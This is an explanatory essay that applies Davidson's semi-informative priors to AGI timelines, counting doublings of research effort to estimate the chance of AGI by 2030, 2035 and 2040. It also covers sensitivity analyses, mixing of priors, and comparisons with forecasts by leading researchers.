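Strangely, the rule also gives the next doubling a higher chance of producing AGI the longer the field fails. Suppose someone in 1956 thought that ten million researcher-years had an even chance of being enough, and used one virtual success. They would give the next doubling a 1% chance after 100,000 researcher-years without AGI, 8% after a million, and 33% after ten million. The chance keeps rising toward 50% because each doubling contains as many researcher-years as all the earlier ones together.

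In a field that grows by 11% a year, the chance of AGI in each year levels off at 10%. Davidson points out that someone using this rule would be no less confident about the coming year after a thousand, or even a million, years of growing but unsuccessful effort. He thinks so much failure should make anyone more pessimistic.

Nobody knows how much work AGI would take, so we have little reason to give every researcher-year the same chance of producing it, as we might for a job of roughly known size, such as digging a canal.

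### From a chance per year to a chance per doubling

Davidson chose his first-trial probability of 1/300 for one calendar year of work by a serious research field, without considering the field's size. He estimates that such a field typically grows 4.3% a year, and sets the chance of AGI per doubling of research effort so that the calendar-year and effort-based priors agree for a field growing at that rate.

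1. At 4.3% a year, cumulative effort doubles every ln 2/ln 1.043 = 16.5 years.
2. The 300 in 1/300 therefore becomes 300/16.5 = 18.2 doublings. This is K, the prior difficulty.
3. With one virtual success, the first doubling has a chance of 1/(K + 1) = 1/19.2, or 5.2%.

Davidson gives the figure as about 6%. The small difference arises because the rate starts at 1/K, or 5.5% per doubling, and falls as the doubling proceeds without success.

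With one virtual success, K is also the median number of doublings to AGI, so the forecaster of 1956 thinks AGI is equally likely to take more or fewer than 18.2 doublings. That many doublings would multiply cumulative effort by about 300,000, which would take 300 years in a field growing at 4.3% a year and 121 years in one growing at 11%.

### Where the 1/300 comes from

Davidson compared AGI with four groups of past or possible achievements and asked what first-trial probability each would suggest.

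| Comparison | Suggested chance per year | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a research field set out to build | At least 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields are trying to build now | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly |
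| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first group he listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. This list is biased because it omits the fields that never reached their goals. To allow for this, his cautious estimate used only a 25% chance that a field succeeds in its first hundred years, which corresponds to 1/300.

The limit from transformative technologies assumes that two have arrived in history, and that they are more likely to arrive in years with more technological progress. AGI is only one possible transformative technology, so it must be less likely to arrive in a given year than any transformative technology. But perhaps no past technology was as transformative as AGI would be, which would make the comparison less useful.

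The third comparison is a check for absurd results. Researchers are currently trying to build many high-impact technologies, so if each had a high chance of success each year, we should expect more of them to arrive in the next decade than seems believable.

The mathematical conjectures have the best data. The research group AI Impacts found that an open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of work. But proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

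Davidson didn't combine these with a formula. He said that if he had to pick one number it would be "~1/300, perhaps higher". Reviewers suggested other comparisons that could easily give lower numbers, including old ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the long gaps between the first idea of a computer or an aeroplane and a working one.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, such base rates provide a useful check because models built from technical details may share the same errors. That is a good reason to use them, but it doesn't make the 1/300 precise. Epoch AI warns that the choice of comparisons makes a very large difference to the result. (Its summary also gives 4% as Davidson's first-trial probability. That is roughly his calendar-year forecast for 2036; the first-trial probability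 is 1/300, or 0.33%.)

### Updating on seventy years of failure

With one virtual success, the chance that AGI arrives within the next d doublings, after D doublings have failed, is

d/(K + D + d)

This is the calendar-year formula with doublings in place of years. It has no "− 1" because the trials here are much smaller than a year.

At 11% growth a year, the seventy years to the end of 2026 contain

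D = 70 × ln 1.11/ln 2 = 10.5 doublings

The next doubling therefore has a chance of 1/(18.2 + 10.5 + 1), or 3.4%, of producing AGI. If it doesn't produce AGI either, the following doubling has a 3.3% chance. The chance of AGI from the two doublings together is 6.5%.

Seventy years without AGI have lowered the estimated chance per doubling by only about a third, from 5.2% to 3.4%. A forecaster who expected AGI to take around 18 doublings wouldn't be very surprised that it hasn't arrived after 10.5. In the denominator, the 18.2 from the original judgement is still larger than the 10.5 from the historical record.

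For the same reason, the first-trial probability has a large effect. If it is 1/100 a year, K is 6.1 and the chance of AGI in the next doubling is 5.7%. If it is 1/1000 a year, K is 61 and the chance is 1.4%. The upper limit is 1/11.5, or 8.7%. The failures since 1956 would bring the chance down to that level even if K were close to zero, which would mean expecting AGI almost immediately in 1956.

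D is uncertain too, but the forecast is much less sensitive to it. If growth was faster after 2012 or 2020, as the flow-to-stock ratio of 0.15 implies, D is about 11 and the chance of AGI in the next doubling is 3.3%.

A bigger problem is the size of the field in 1956. Ten and a half doublings multiply cumulative effort by about 1,500, so the rough total of 5.9 million researcher-years implies nearly 4,000 before 1956, which seems far too many for a field that was just starting. If the real number was 100, then D is nearly 16, and the chance for the next doubling would still be 2.9%.

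### How strongly failures should count

If a is the number of virtual successes, the general formula for the chance of AGI in the next d doublings is

1 − ((aK + D)/(aK + D + d))^a

When a is 1, the formula reduces to d/(K + D + d). It comes from describing the unknown rate of success per doubling with a gamma distribution, a standard family of probability curves over positive numbers. The curve's average is 1/K for any a. A larger a makes the curve narrower, so the forecaster starts out more confident about how hard AGI is.

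The table uses K = 18.2 and D = 10.5.

| Virtual successes | First doubling after 1956 | Next doubling after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 5.0% |

A forecaster who uses 0.1 starts out thinking that AGI is either quite easy or extremely hard. A few failures rule out "quite easy", and the estimated chance of AGI falls sharply. A forecaster who uses 10 is nearly certain from the start how hard AGI is, as if many very similar projects had already shown how long such work takes.

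Davidson tests these values against a starting chance of 1/100 a year. With 0.1 virtual successes, fifty failures in a row cut the estimate to 1/600, which is too large a drop because a run that long happens about 60% of the time at the starting rate. With 10 virtual successes, the estimate hardly moves even after a hundred failures in a row, which have only a 37% chance and so should change the forecaster's mind noticeably.

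His comparisons for AGI differ widely, which is a reason not to be confident about the difficulty and so to prefer a small value of a. He also thinks very low chances of success are more plausible than slightly higher ones, and the distribution has that shape only if a is at most 1. Setting a to exactly 1 is also convenient because it makes K the median.

The choice between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes matters more when trials are measured in research effort than in calendar years, because a fast-growing field has then accumulated more failed trials. Davidson's effort-based probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 7.9% with one virtual success to 5.8% with half of one. But someone who switches to 0.5 should probably also raise the first-trial probability. For example, keeping a 50% chance of success in the first hundred years would require a first-year chance of about 1/50 instead of 1/100.

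A later start date has the opposite effect. Counting failures only from 2000 would raise Davidson's figure for 2036 to about 10% and the chance for the next doubling from 3.4% to 4.3%. He gives both changes some weight and treats them as cancelling out.

### Whether 4.3% is too low

The 4.3% comes from Bloom and colleagues' data on US research from 1930 to 2014. It is how fast AI research would have grown if it had kept a constant share of the total. But the 1/300 came mainly from the records of individual fields that set out to build something ambitious, and there is no particular reason to think those fields grew at the average rate for all research.

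The fields on Davidson's list may well have grown faster than the 4.3% a year he assumed. He notes that this average could hide a few large fields growing by 1% and many small ones growing by 8%. A field that eventually succeeds probably also attracts people along the way. If the fields on his list grew by 8.6% a year, the highest rate for an individual field in the data he used, they doubled twice as often as he assumed. Their successes therefore took more doublings, so the chance per doubling must be lower.

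If successful fields typically grew by 8.6% a year, a doubling would take 8.4 years and K would rise to 35.7. Davidson's chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 7.9% to 5.1%, and the chance for the next doubling after 2026 would fall from 3.4% to 2.1%. With typical growth of 6%, the chance for that doubling would be 2.7%. If successful fields typically grew by 11%, like AI, the effort-based prior would give the same answers as the calendar-year prior for as long as AI's growth stayed at 11%.

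A table in Davidson's appendix is labelled 4.3% but gives results for the 8.6% case. With D at 9.6 in 2020 and 2.4 more doublings by 2036, the K of 35.7 for the 8.6% case gives 2.4/(35.7 + 9.6 + 2.4), or about 5%, which matches the table. The K of 18.2 for the 4.3% case gives 8%.

Another reason to think that successful fields went through more doublings than the 4.3% implies is that a new field's cumulative effort doubles very quickly at first. Even if the field hires slowly, its second year of work doubles the total from its first. If cumulative effort grows at a steady 4.3% a year, it doubles 4.6 times in 75 years. If the field instead starts from nothing and its headcount grows by 4.3% a year, its cumulative effort doubles 9 times between the end of the first year and the end of the 75th.

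To treat AI the same way, we should assume it also started from nothing, in 1956, which raises D to 13.7. If a typical field still has a 25% chance of success in its first hundred years, K becomes about 32 and the chance of AGI in the next doubling is just over 2%. This is close to the result for a hiring rate of 8.6%, although the rate here is still 4.3%.

Davidson says he tried not to let fast-growing fields influence his 1/300, and the main case keeps his 4.3% so that its results can be compared with his. But the arguments for a higher rate are stronger than those for a lower one. On this point, 3.4% is more likely to be too high than too low.

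### Priors in which the chance rises

The effort-based prior has its highest chance per doubling at the beginning, which can't be right, because nobody could have built AGI in 1957. One way to fix this is to assume that AGI needs several separate achievements, each with its own unknown chance. The chance of completing all of them then starts near zero and rises for some decades before slowly declining.

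Davidson tested the effect of requiring several achievements for AGI, using calendar years and keeping the chance of AGI in the first hundred years fixed. The probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. It rose because requiring more achievements moves probability out of the early decades, and because the model doesn't fix how many achievements are still missing. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) uses a related model in which transformative AI needs an uncertain number of breakthroughs and each month brings an uncertain chance of one. Its trials are months, so faster growth in research effort wouldn't change its forecast. Requiring several achievements could raise the chance for the next doubling somewhat, but in Davidson's tests the change was less than twofold.

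A larger change comes from assuming an end point, an amount of effort that would certainly be enough. The log-uniform prior spreads probability evenly over all the doublings from the start date up to the end point. If the end point is E doublings after 1956, the chance of AGI in the next d doublings is

d/(E − D)

Here each failed doubling raises the chance for the next, because fewer doublings remain in which AGI could arrive. With an end point of 40 doublings, the chance for the next one is 1/(40 − 10.5), or 3.4%, the same as in the main case. After ten more failed doublings, it rises to 5.1% under the log-uniform prior but falls to 2.5% under the effort-based prior.

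The result depends heavily on the end point. If the end point is 20 doublings, or about 700 times today's cumulative effort, the next doubling would get 10.6%. A forecaster needs a good reason to choose 20 over 40, and can't get one from the number of researcher-years. The forecaster can't remove the end point either, because equal probabilities for infinitely many doublings can't add up to 1.

Computing power has a more natural end point. Davidson used a log-uniform prior from 10^21 operations, enough to run a human brain for two weeks, to 10^41, a rough estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution. He reserved 20% for the possibility that even 10^41 operations wouldn't be enough. Each of the 20 tenfold increases initially had a 4% chance of producing AGI. By 2020 this had risen to about 4.5% per tenfold increase, because developers had already passed the first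 2.7 without building AGI.

The effort-based formula is a poor choice for someone with an end point in mind. It always leaves a lot of probability for extremely long waits, so it can make AGI likely by the end point only by making it very likely near the start. In Davidson's example, AGI needs at least 10^20 operations and has a 90% chance of needing no more than 10^40. With one virtual success, the formula puts more than half the probability below 10^23. Raising the 90% to 95% puts more than half of it below 10^21.

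The effort-based prior does imply those long waits. Davidson calculated that if the number of AI researchers grew by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stayed constant, the forecaster of 1956 should give a probability of about 40% to AGI taking more than a million years. The probability is this high because doublings become extremely slow once the field stops growing. Anyone who finds this result absurd has some reason to believe in an end point, even if they can't say where it is.

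## Probabilities for 2030, 2035 and 2040, and why they exceed the calendar-year figures

If the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year, the effort-based prior gives a 2.7% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, 5.6% by the end of 2035 and 8.1% by the end of 2040. The calendar-year prior gives 1.1%, 2.4% and 3.6% for the same dates. Both priors use a first-trial probability of 1/300 a year and count failures from 1956. The effort-based figures are higher because AI research is growing faster than a typical research field, so the coming years contain more trials. The effort-based prior also counts more past failures, but these lower the forecast by less than the extra future trials raise it.

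### The forecast

The chance of AGI within the next d doublings of cumulative effort is d/(K + D + d), where K, the prior difficulty, is 18.2 doublings and D, the number of doublings since 1956, is 10.5. Here is the calculation for 2035 on the 11% path.

1. Count the doublings from the end of 2026 to the end of 2035: d = 1.70.
2. Add them to K and D: 18.2 + 10.5 + 1.7 = 30.4.
3. Divide: 1.70/30.4 = 5.6%.

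Under the calendar-year prior, the prior difficulty is 300 years, 70 years have failed and nine remain, so the chance is 9/(300 + 70 + 9), or 2.4%. (Leaving out the yearly formula's "− 1" changes the 2040 figure by only 0.01 percentage points.)

The table gives the chance of AGI by the end of each year, assuming that nobody has built it by the end of 2026.

| Prior and growth path | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
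|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar-year prior | 1.1% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Effort-based, headcount frozen | 2.3% | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| Effort-based, 11% a year | 2.7% | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| Effort-based, 25% a year (upper bound) | 3.3% | 7.7% | 12.1% |
| Effort-based, 25% a year to 2030, then 4% | 3.3% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The effort-based prior gives a higher chance of AGI than the calendar-year prior on every path, even if hiring stops today. A frozen workforce would still add 15% to cumulative effort in 2027, while a typical field adds 4.3% a year, so the frozen path's 2030 figure is more than twice the calendar-year figure. By 2040 it is only one and a half times the calendar-year figure, because the same workforce adds a smaller percentage each year.

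The choice of path makes little difference for 2030, when the four effort-based figures lie within one percentage point of each other. It matters more for 2040, when they range from 5.4% to 12.1%, or from 5.4% to 8.6% excluding the 25% upper bound.

### A check against the 2021 results

The same formula reproduces Davidson's 2021 results. At 11% growth, the 64 years to the end of 2020 contain 9.64 doublings and the sixteen years to the end of 2036 contain 2.41. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 2.41/(18.2 + 9.64 + 2.41), or just under 8.0%, compared with 7.9% in his table. At 21% growth, the formula gives 10.9%, compared with his 11%.

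His 8% estimate covered sixteen years, six of which have passed without AGI. If the field had kept growing at a steady 11%, the chance of AGI in the remaining ten years would be 5.0%. The main forecast gives 6.1% by the end of 2036 on the 11% path. This figure is higher because the forecast assumes that hiring has sped up, which makes the present workforce larger relative to all past research than steady growth would have made it.

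### Why the extra failures don't cancel the extra trials

To see why the two don't cancel, we can take Davidson's 2021 case and change the past and the future separately.

- If AI research grew at the typical 4.3% both before and after 2020, the past would contain 3.9 doublings and the next sixteen years would contain 0.97. The chance would be 0.97/(18.2 + 3.9 + 0.97), or 4.2%, the same as under the calendar-year prior.
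- If only the future grew at 11%, the next sixteen years would contain 2.41 doublings. The chance would rise to 2.41/(18.2 + 3.9 + 2.41), or 9.8%.
- If the past grew at 11% too, it would contain 9.6 doublings. The chance would fall to 2.41/(18.2 + 9.6 + 2.41), or 8.0%.

The extra trials add 5.6 percentage points to the chance, and the extra failures subtract 1.9. Both numbers rise about two and a half times, but the trials have the larger effect because the chance is nearly proportional to them. The failures are only one part of the denominator, and the largest part, the prior difficulty of 18.2 doublings, doesn't change.

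The same two adjustments produce the 2040 forecast. On the 11% path, the fourteen years from the end of 2026 contain as many doublings as 42 years of typical growth. Counting those extra trials but leaving the past at 70 typical years would raise the calendar-year figure from 3.6% to 10.1%. Also counting the extra past failures lowers it to 8.1%.

There is a shorter way to see the same thing when growth is steady. Since 18.2 doublings take only 121 years at 11% growth, we can keep counting in calendar years and replace the 300 with 121:

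16/(121 + 64 + 16) = 8.0%

Faster growth changes only how long a forecaster in 1956 should have expected AGI to take. The 64 years without AGI and the sixteen future years stay the same. A shorter expected wait makes AGI more likely in any given period, but it also makes 64 years without AGI more surprising.

This also explains why growth makes the largest relative difference for someone who starts out pessimistic. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, Davidson's switch from calendar years to research effort raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 1.5% to 3.3%. With 1/100 it rises from 8.9% to 13%, and with 1/50 from 12% to 16%. The relative increase is smaller for an optimist because past failures already make up much of the denominator, and faster growth increases those failures too.

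### The ceiling under steady growth

However fast a field grows, steady growth can raise the forecast only so far. Let c be the number of doublings per year, n the number of failed years and m the number of years ahead. Then the chance is

cm/(K + cn + cm) = m/(K/c + n + m)

As growth gets faster, K/c shrinks towards zero and the chance approaches m/(n + m). With failures counted from 1956, the limit for the period from the end of 2020 to the end of 2036 is 16/80, or 20%. Even a field that had grown by 1,000% a year since 1956 would have a chance below 20%, because its past would contain a very large number of failures.

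Laplace's rule gives almost exactly the same answer, 16/81, because in both cases the forecaster starts out expecting success so soon that the estimate comes to depend almost entirely on the record of failure. Davidson found that his priors all behave like this after enough failures, whatever first-trial probability they started with. With one virtual success, the forecaster then sees an even chance of success within a period as long as the wait so far. After 64 years without AGI, for example, the chance of AGI in the next 64 would be one half.

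For many things, the longer they have lasted, the longer they tend to keep lasting. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that this pattern can arise even if they don't become more durable with age. If the chance of ending each year is constant but unknown, each year of survival is evidence that the chance is low. Similarly, each year without AGI is evidence that AGI is hard, even if research never becomes less productive.

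This reasoning can be silly when used alone. In Davidson's example, someone who knew only that a new building had stood for a month might guess that it would stand for another month, but most buildings last much longer. The first-trial probability includes this sort of background knowledge, which is why his forecasts stay well below the ceiling.

Fewer virtual successes also lower the ceiling. With half a virtual success, the ceiling is 1 − √(64/80), or 10.6%. In Davidson's high case, which has a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 16% growth, using half a virtual success lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 15% to 8.8%.

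If research effort grew steadily from 1956 onward, the chance of AGI, counted from the end of 2026, would be at most 5.4% by 2030, 11.4% by 2035 and 16.7% by 2040. All the figures in the forecast table are below these limits, although the paths don't assume steady growth.

### What acceleration can add

A field that speeds up can exceed the ceiling, because its future trials increase while its past failures stay the same. But a moderate acceleration makes surprisingly little difference. The Open Philanthropy report compares a field that always grows by 16% a year with one that speeds up from 11% to 16% in 2020. The second field has fewer past failures, but it also gets fewer doublings after 2020.

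The first-trial probability determines which of these matters more. At 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 9.6% for the field that speeds up and 9.7% for the one that always grew by 16%. At 1/100, the chances are 15.9% and 14.8%. A higher first-trial probability gives past failures more weight in the calculation, so having fewer of them raises the chance of AGI more.

To pass the 16.7% limit for 2040, the AI workforce would have to grow by about 41% a year from now on. Human hiring can't achieve this, because the workforce would have to be more than 120 times its present size by 2040, or over 100 million people if there are 890,000 AI researchers today.

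AI systems that do research might double research effort many more times. In the conservative scenario of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after it reaches parity with human research effort, a ten-million-fold increase in total. If cumulative effort grew by the same factor, it would double 23 times, and the formula would give a 45% chance of AGI. In the paper's aggressive scenario, effort grows 25-fold a year.

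These growth rates are of limited use for forecasting AGI because they start from the point when AI already matches human researchers, and by then AGI would have arrived or be very close. AI labour can raise the forecast only if it adds a great deal of research effort while still falling well short of AGI. Including it in the formula would also require a reason to treat a year of an AI system's work as equal to a year of a person's, since the formula's K came from fields staffed by people.

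### The effect of the start date

A later start date raises the ceiling on the probability because fewer failures count. If failures count only from 2000, the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 could be at most 16/36, or 44%, under steady growth. With that start date, Davidson's high case rises from 15% to 25%.

The start date matters more for an effort-based prior than for a calendar-year one. On the 11% path, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2040 from 8.1% to 10.2%, while the calendar-year figure rises only from 3.6% to 4.1%. AI research grew quickly between 1956 and 2000, so that period contains many more trials than it would in a typical field, and starting in 2000 leaves out more failures.

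Counting AI's failures from 1956 matches the way the first-trial probability of 1/300 was estimated, which was mainly from fields timed from the beginning of serious work. Many of those fields presumably also spent decades waiting for some necessary tool. The argument for counting from 2000 is that computing power comparable to a brain was unaffordable before then, so earlier failures are weak evidence about what researchers can do with it. But someone who counts from 2000 for that reason should try to start equally late in the comparison fields, which would change the first-trial probability too.

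The count of trials could arguably start much earlier, since people have always tried to automate their work. When Davidson starts it in 5000 BC and weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period up to 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to around 3%. Counting every calendar year equally would reduce it to 0.22%, but he rejects this because it treats a year in ancient Egypt as equal to a year of modern research.

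An effort-based prior hardly needs this correction, because there were no AI researchers or digital computers before 1940. Its results depend instead on how much relevant research people had done by 1956. If that total was 100 researcher-years rather than nearly 4,000, the chance of AGI by 2040 on the 11% path would be 6.9% instead of 8.1%.

### When the advantage ends

The effort-based prior gives AGI a higher chance in the coming year than the calendar-year prior only while cumulative effort is growing fast enough. At the end of 2026, the calendar-year prior gives a chance of 1/370 per year. The effort-based prior gives 1/(K + D) per doubling, or about 1/28.8. The two are equal when cumulative effort grows at a continuous rate of

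ln 2 × 28.8/370 = 0.054

which is about 5.5% a year.

This break-even rate is higher than the typical growth rate of 4.3% because AI research has already grown unusually fast. Its 10.5 doublings without AGI are equivalent to about 174 years of research growing at the typical rate, while the calendar-year prior includes only 70 years without AGI. Past failure therefore lowers the effort-based probability more, and research must grow faster for the two priors to give the same result. If AI research had grown by 4.3% a year since 1956, the break-even rate would also be 4.3%.

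The 5.5% break-even rate applies to the growth of cumulative effort, which can continue long after hiring stops. On the frozen path, this growth falls below 5.5% a year in 2038. On the path that slows to 4% after 2030, it is still above 8% in 2040 and doesn't fall below 5.5% until the early 2050s. On the 11% path, it never falls below 5.5%, although the two priors' yearly chances of AGI slowly converge over the centuries as failures accumulate.

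Even on the frozen path, the effort-based figure for 2040 is 5.4%, compared with 3.6% for the calendar-year prior. The figure for each date adds up the chances from all the years before it, so a slowdown reduces only what later years add. The frozen path's yearly chance falls from 0.7% in 2027 to 0.24% in 2040, while the calendar-year prior's stays close to 0.26%. By the end of 2038, the frozen path has a total of 4.9%, compared with 3.1% for the calendar-year prior. The calendar-year prior then catches up so slowly that the totals don't meet until about 2060, when both are around 8%.

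The effort-based prior's higher early probabilities apply to a forecast made in 2026. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2038, a forecaster has to count the years since 2026 as failures, and the probability once assigned to those years no longer adds to the forecast. If the workforce had stayed the same size throughout, the effort-based prior would then give a 2.0% chance of AGI in the following ten years, compared with 2.6% under the calendar-year prior.

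The timing depends heavily on how fast successful fields typically grew. If they grew by 8.6% a year, the break-even rate would be about 9%, and the frozen path would fall below it in 2031. Its chance of AGI by 2040 would be 3.4%, slightly less than the calendar-year prior's 3.6%. So effort-based forecasts are higher even without further hiring in the main case, but a reasonable change to this one input reverses that result.

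### Which inputs matter most

The first-trial probability affects the forecast far more than any other input. The table starts from the main forecast of 8.1% by 2040 on the 11% path and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Values tried | Chance of AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1000 to 1/100 | 3.4% to 13.2% |
| Flow-to-stock ratio | 0.10 to 0.25 | 6.7% to 9.9% |
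| Growth of the workforce | Frozen, to 25% until 2030 and then 4% | 5.4% to 8.6% |
| Typical growth rate of a field | 8.6% to 4.3% | 5.2% to 8.1% |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 to 1 | 5.9% to 8.1% |
| Start date | 1956 to 2000 | 8.1% to 10.2% |
| Research done before 1956 | 100 to about 4,000 researcher-years | 6.9% to 8.1% |

The range for the first-trial probability is nearly ten percentage points wide, about three times as wide as the next widest. Davidson thinks it would be difficult to justify a value below 1/3000 or above 1/50, and using those limits would widen the range to between 1.3% and 15.7%. Better data on AI hiring would not narrow it, because the first-trial probability comes from judgements about other fields.

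If 1/1000 and 1/100 had equal weight in 1956, the combined chance of AGI by 2040 is now 6.4%. This is lower than the 8.3% given by a simple average of the two forecasts, because seventy years without AGI are evidence for the lower value. Starting from 1/1000, the chance of 10.5 doublings without AGI was 85%, compared with 37% starting from 1/100, so the lower value should now have 70% of the weight.

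Workforce growth matters less than its place in the forecast might suggest. If we included the upper bound of 25% growth until 2040, its range would extend to 12.1% and it would rank second. The flow-to-stock ratio has an equally wide range in the table, but only because we included the unlikely value of 0.25. For ratios between 0.10 and 0.15, the chance ranges only from 6.7% to 8.1%.

The ranking is different for nearer dates. Raising the ratio from 0.10 to 0.25 raises the chance by 2030 from 2.0% to 3.9%, while the chance varies only from 2.3% to 3.3% across the growth paths. A forecaster interested in 2030 should therefore put more effort into measuring the present workforce against past research than into predicting how many people the field will hire.

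Some inputs can offset each other. With a 2000 start date and half a virtual success, the chance of AGI by 2040 is 8.5%, close to the main forecast. Davidson also found that the later start date slightly outweighs the smaller number of virtual successes when both are used. A 2000 start date and a first-trial probability of 1/100 both raise the chance, and together they give 20%. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that priors of this kind usually imply later dates than forecasts based on the details of AI technology, though the gap narrows a good deal under some settings. An optimistic first-trial probability and a late start date narrow it most.

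The main forecast is probably somewhat too high, given its own method, because its flow-to-stock ratio is a little high and its typical growth rate is probably too low. With a ratio of 0.12 and a typical growth rate of 6%, the chance of AGI by 2040 on the 11% path is 6.0%.

To bring the figure below 5% by changing only the first-trial probability, that probability would have to be under about 1/620. Someone who chose that value in 1956 would have thought that a field growing at the typical rate would probably need more than six centuries to build AGI. The seventy years of failure since then can't justify so low a forecast by themselves, because the main forecast already accounts for them and is still 8.1%.

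## Combining the result with other priors and with evidence about current AI

The effort-based prior gives a 2.7% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, yet some leading AI researchers expect AGI before then. Both views can be reasonable because the researchers also use evidence about what AI systems can do.

To turn the prior into a full forecast, we first mix it with other priors, in case counting research effort is the wrong approach. This lowers the figure for 2030 to about 1.6%. We then update on evidence about current AI, which can raise the figure much more than the mixing lowers it.

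### Mixing the priors

A forecaster who can't decide between counting years and counting research effort can give each prior a weight and average the two forecasts. The weights have to change over time, because each year without AGI is stronger evidence against a prior that gave AGI a higher chance of arriving by then. We update the weights by multiplying each one by the chance its prior gave to there being no AGI so far, then rescaling them to add up to 100%.

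Davidson tried combining a calendar-year prior with an effort-based prior, using weights that start equal in 1956 and are then updated. The calendar-year prior gave an 82% chance of no AGI by the end of 2020, and the effort-based prior gave 65%. The weight on the effort-based prior therefore falls from 50% to 44%, and the mixture gives a 5.9% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 6.1% if the weights were fixed. The difference is small because both priors made the lack of AGI by 2020 fairly likely.

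Davidson first thought that updating the weights was optional, but fixed weights lead to contradictions. For example, a button might either make a sound half the time or never make one, with both possibilities equally likely. Someone who keeps 50% on each possibility gives every press a 25% chance of a sound, which comes to a 58% chance of at least one sound over three presses. But the same person thinks there's a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so the chance of hearing one can't be more than 50%. Each silent press should shift some weight towards the possibility that the button never makes a sound.

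Updating matters much more when one of the rules is extreme. One such rule treats the present as a random point in all the research that will ever precede AGI. There is then an even chance that more than half of that research has already happened, which means a 50% chance of AGI within the next doubling of cumulative effort, ending in early 2032 on the 11% path. By the same reasoning, each earlier doubling also had a 50% chance of producing AGI, so the chance of 10.5 doublings without it was about 1 in 1,450. A forecaster who began with equal weights on this rule and the effort-based prior should now give the rule a weight of about 0.1%.

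### The possibility that AGI is impossible

All the priors so far imply that enough research will eventually produce AGI. Davidson also gives some weight to AGI being impossible, 10% in his central estimate and 20% in his lowest. He thinks this weight should be fairly small, because most experts consider AGI feasible and humans show that general intelligence can exist. He raised it slightly to allow for the view that AGI has so many separate requirements that a century of work has almost no chance of meeting them all.

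If we assign a 20% probability in 1956 to AGI being impossible and the rest to the effort-based prior, the probability that it is impossible rises to 28% by 2020 because AGI has not yet been developed. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.7%, compared with 7.9% under the effort-based prior alone.

More optimistic priors, like Laplace's rule, shift far more weight to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. With calendar years as trials and a first-trial probability of 1/10, that weight rises from 20% to 67%. Davidson thinks this shift is far too large, and takes it as a strong reason to use a first-trial probability below 1/20.

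The table shows a similar mixture updated to the end of 2026. The mixture starts with 10% on impossibility and 45% on each of the other two priors.

| Prior | Weight in 1956 | Chance it gave to no AGI by the end of 2026 | Weight now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar-year | 45% | 81% | 49% |
| Effort-based | 45% | 63% | 38% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% |

On the 11% path, this mixture gives a 1.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, 3.3% by 2035 and 4.8% by 2040. These are about three fifths of the effort-based figures. Davidson's central estimate also gives 30% weight to priors based on computing power, which put the chance of AGI by 2036 at around 15%. Including them would raise the mixture's probabilities.

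### What leading researchers expect

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, sees a 50% chance of "Minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*. Under the effort-based prior, the chance of AGI by the start of 2028 is 0.7%.

But Legg is forecasting something easier, which he calls Minimal AGI. This is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. His proposed test is still demanding: the system must pass on all of these tasks, and teams of people with full access to it must fail to find a weak point after months of searching. What he calls full AGI would also cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after Minimal AGI.

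Davidson's definition, which requires a program to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, is much closer to Legg's full AGI. If Minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. The effort-based prior gives a 4.5% chance of AGI by the end of 2033. Davidson's definition also requires AGI to cost no more than a human, which could delay it further.

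DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). He uses AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. His proposed "Einstein Test" is whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could come up with general relativity, which very few humans could have done. His forecast conflicts with the prior, which gives a 2.1% chance of AGI by the end of 2029.

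Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a more cautious view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They agree that advanced AI is transformative, but they expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society more than the pace of technical progress does. Their claim is about the effects of AI, so it's compatible with an early date for AGI. A program could match any human at any cognitive task years before most companies had reorganised to use it.

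In a separate post, Narayanan responds to an Anthropic chart of how much of its AI development work AI now does, and his argument bears more directly on the date of AGI. He points out that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, but still need engineers and deliver software only moderately faster. He expects the same elsewhere, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the hard-to-specify work in between. That work is also cognitive, so if AI can't do it, it isn't yet AGI by Davidson's definition.

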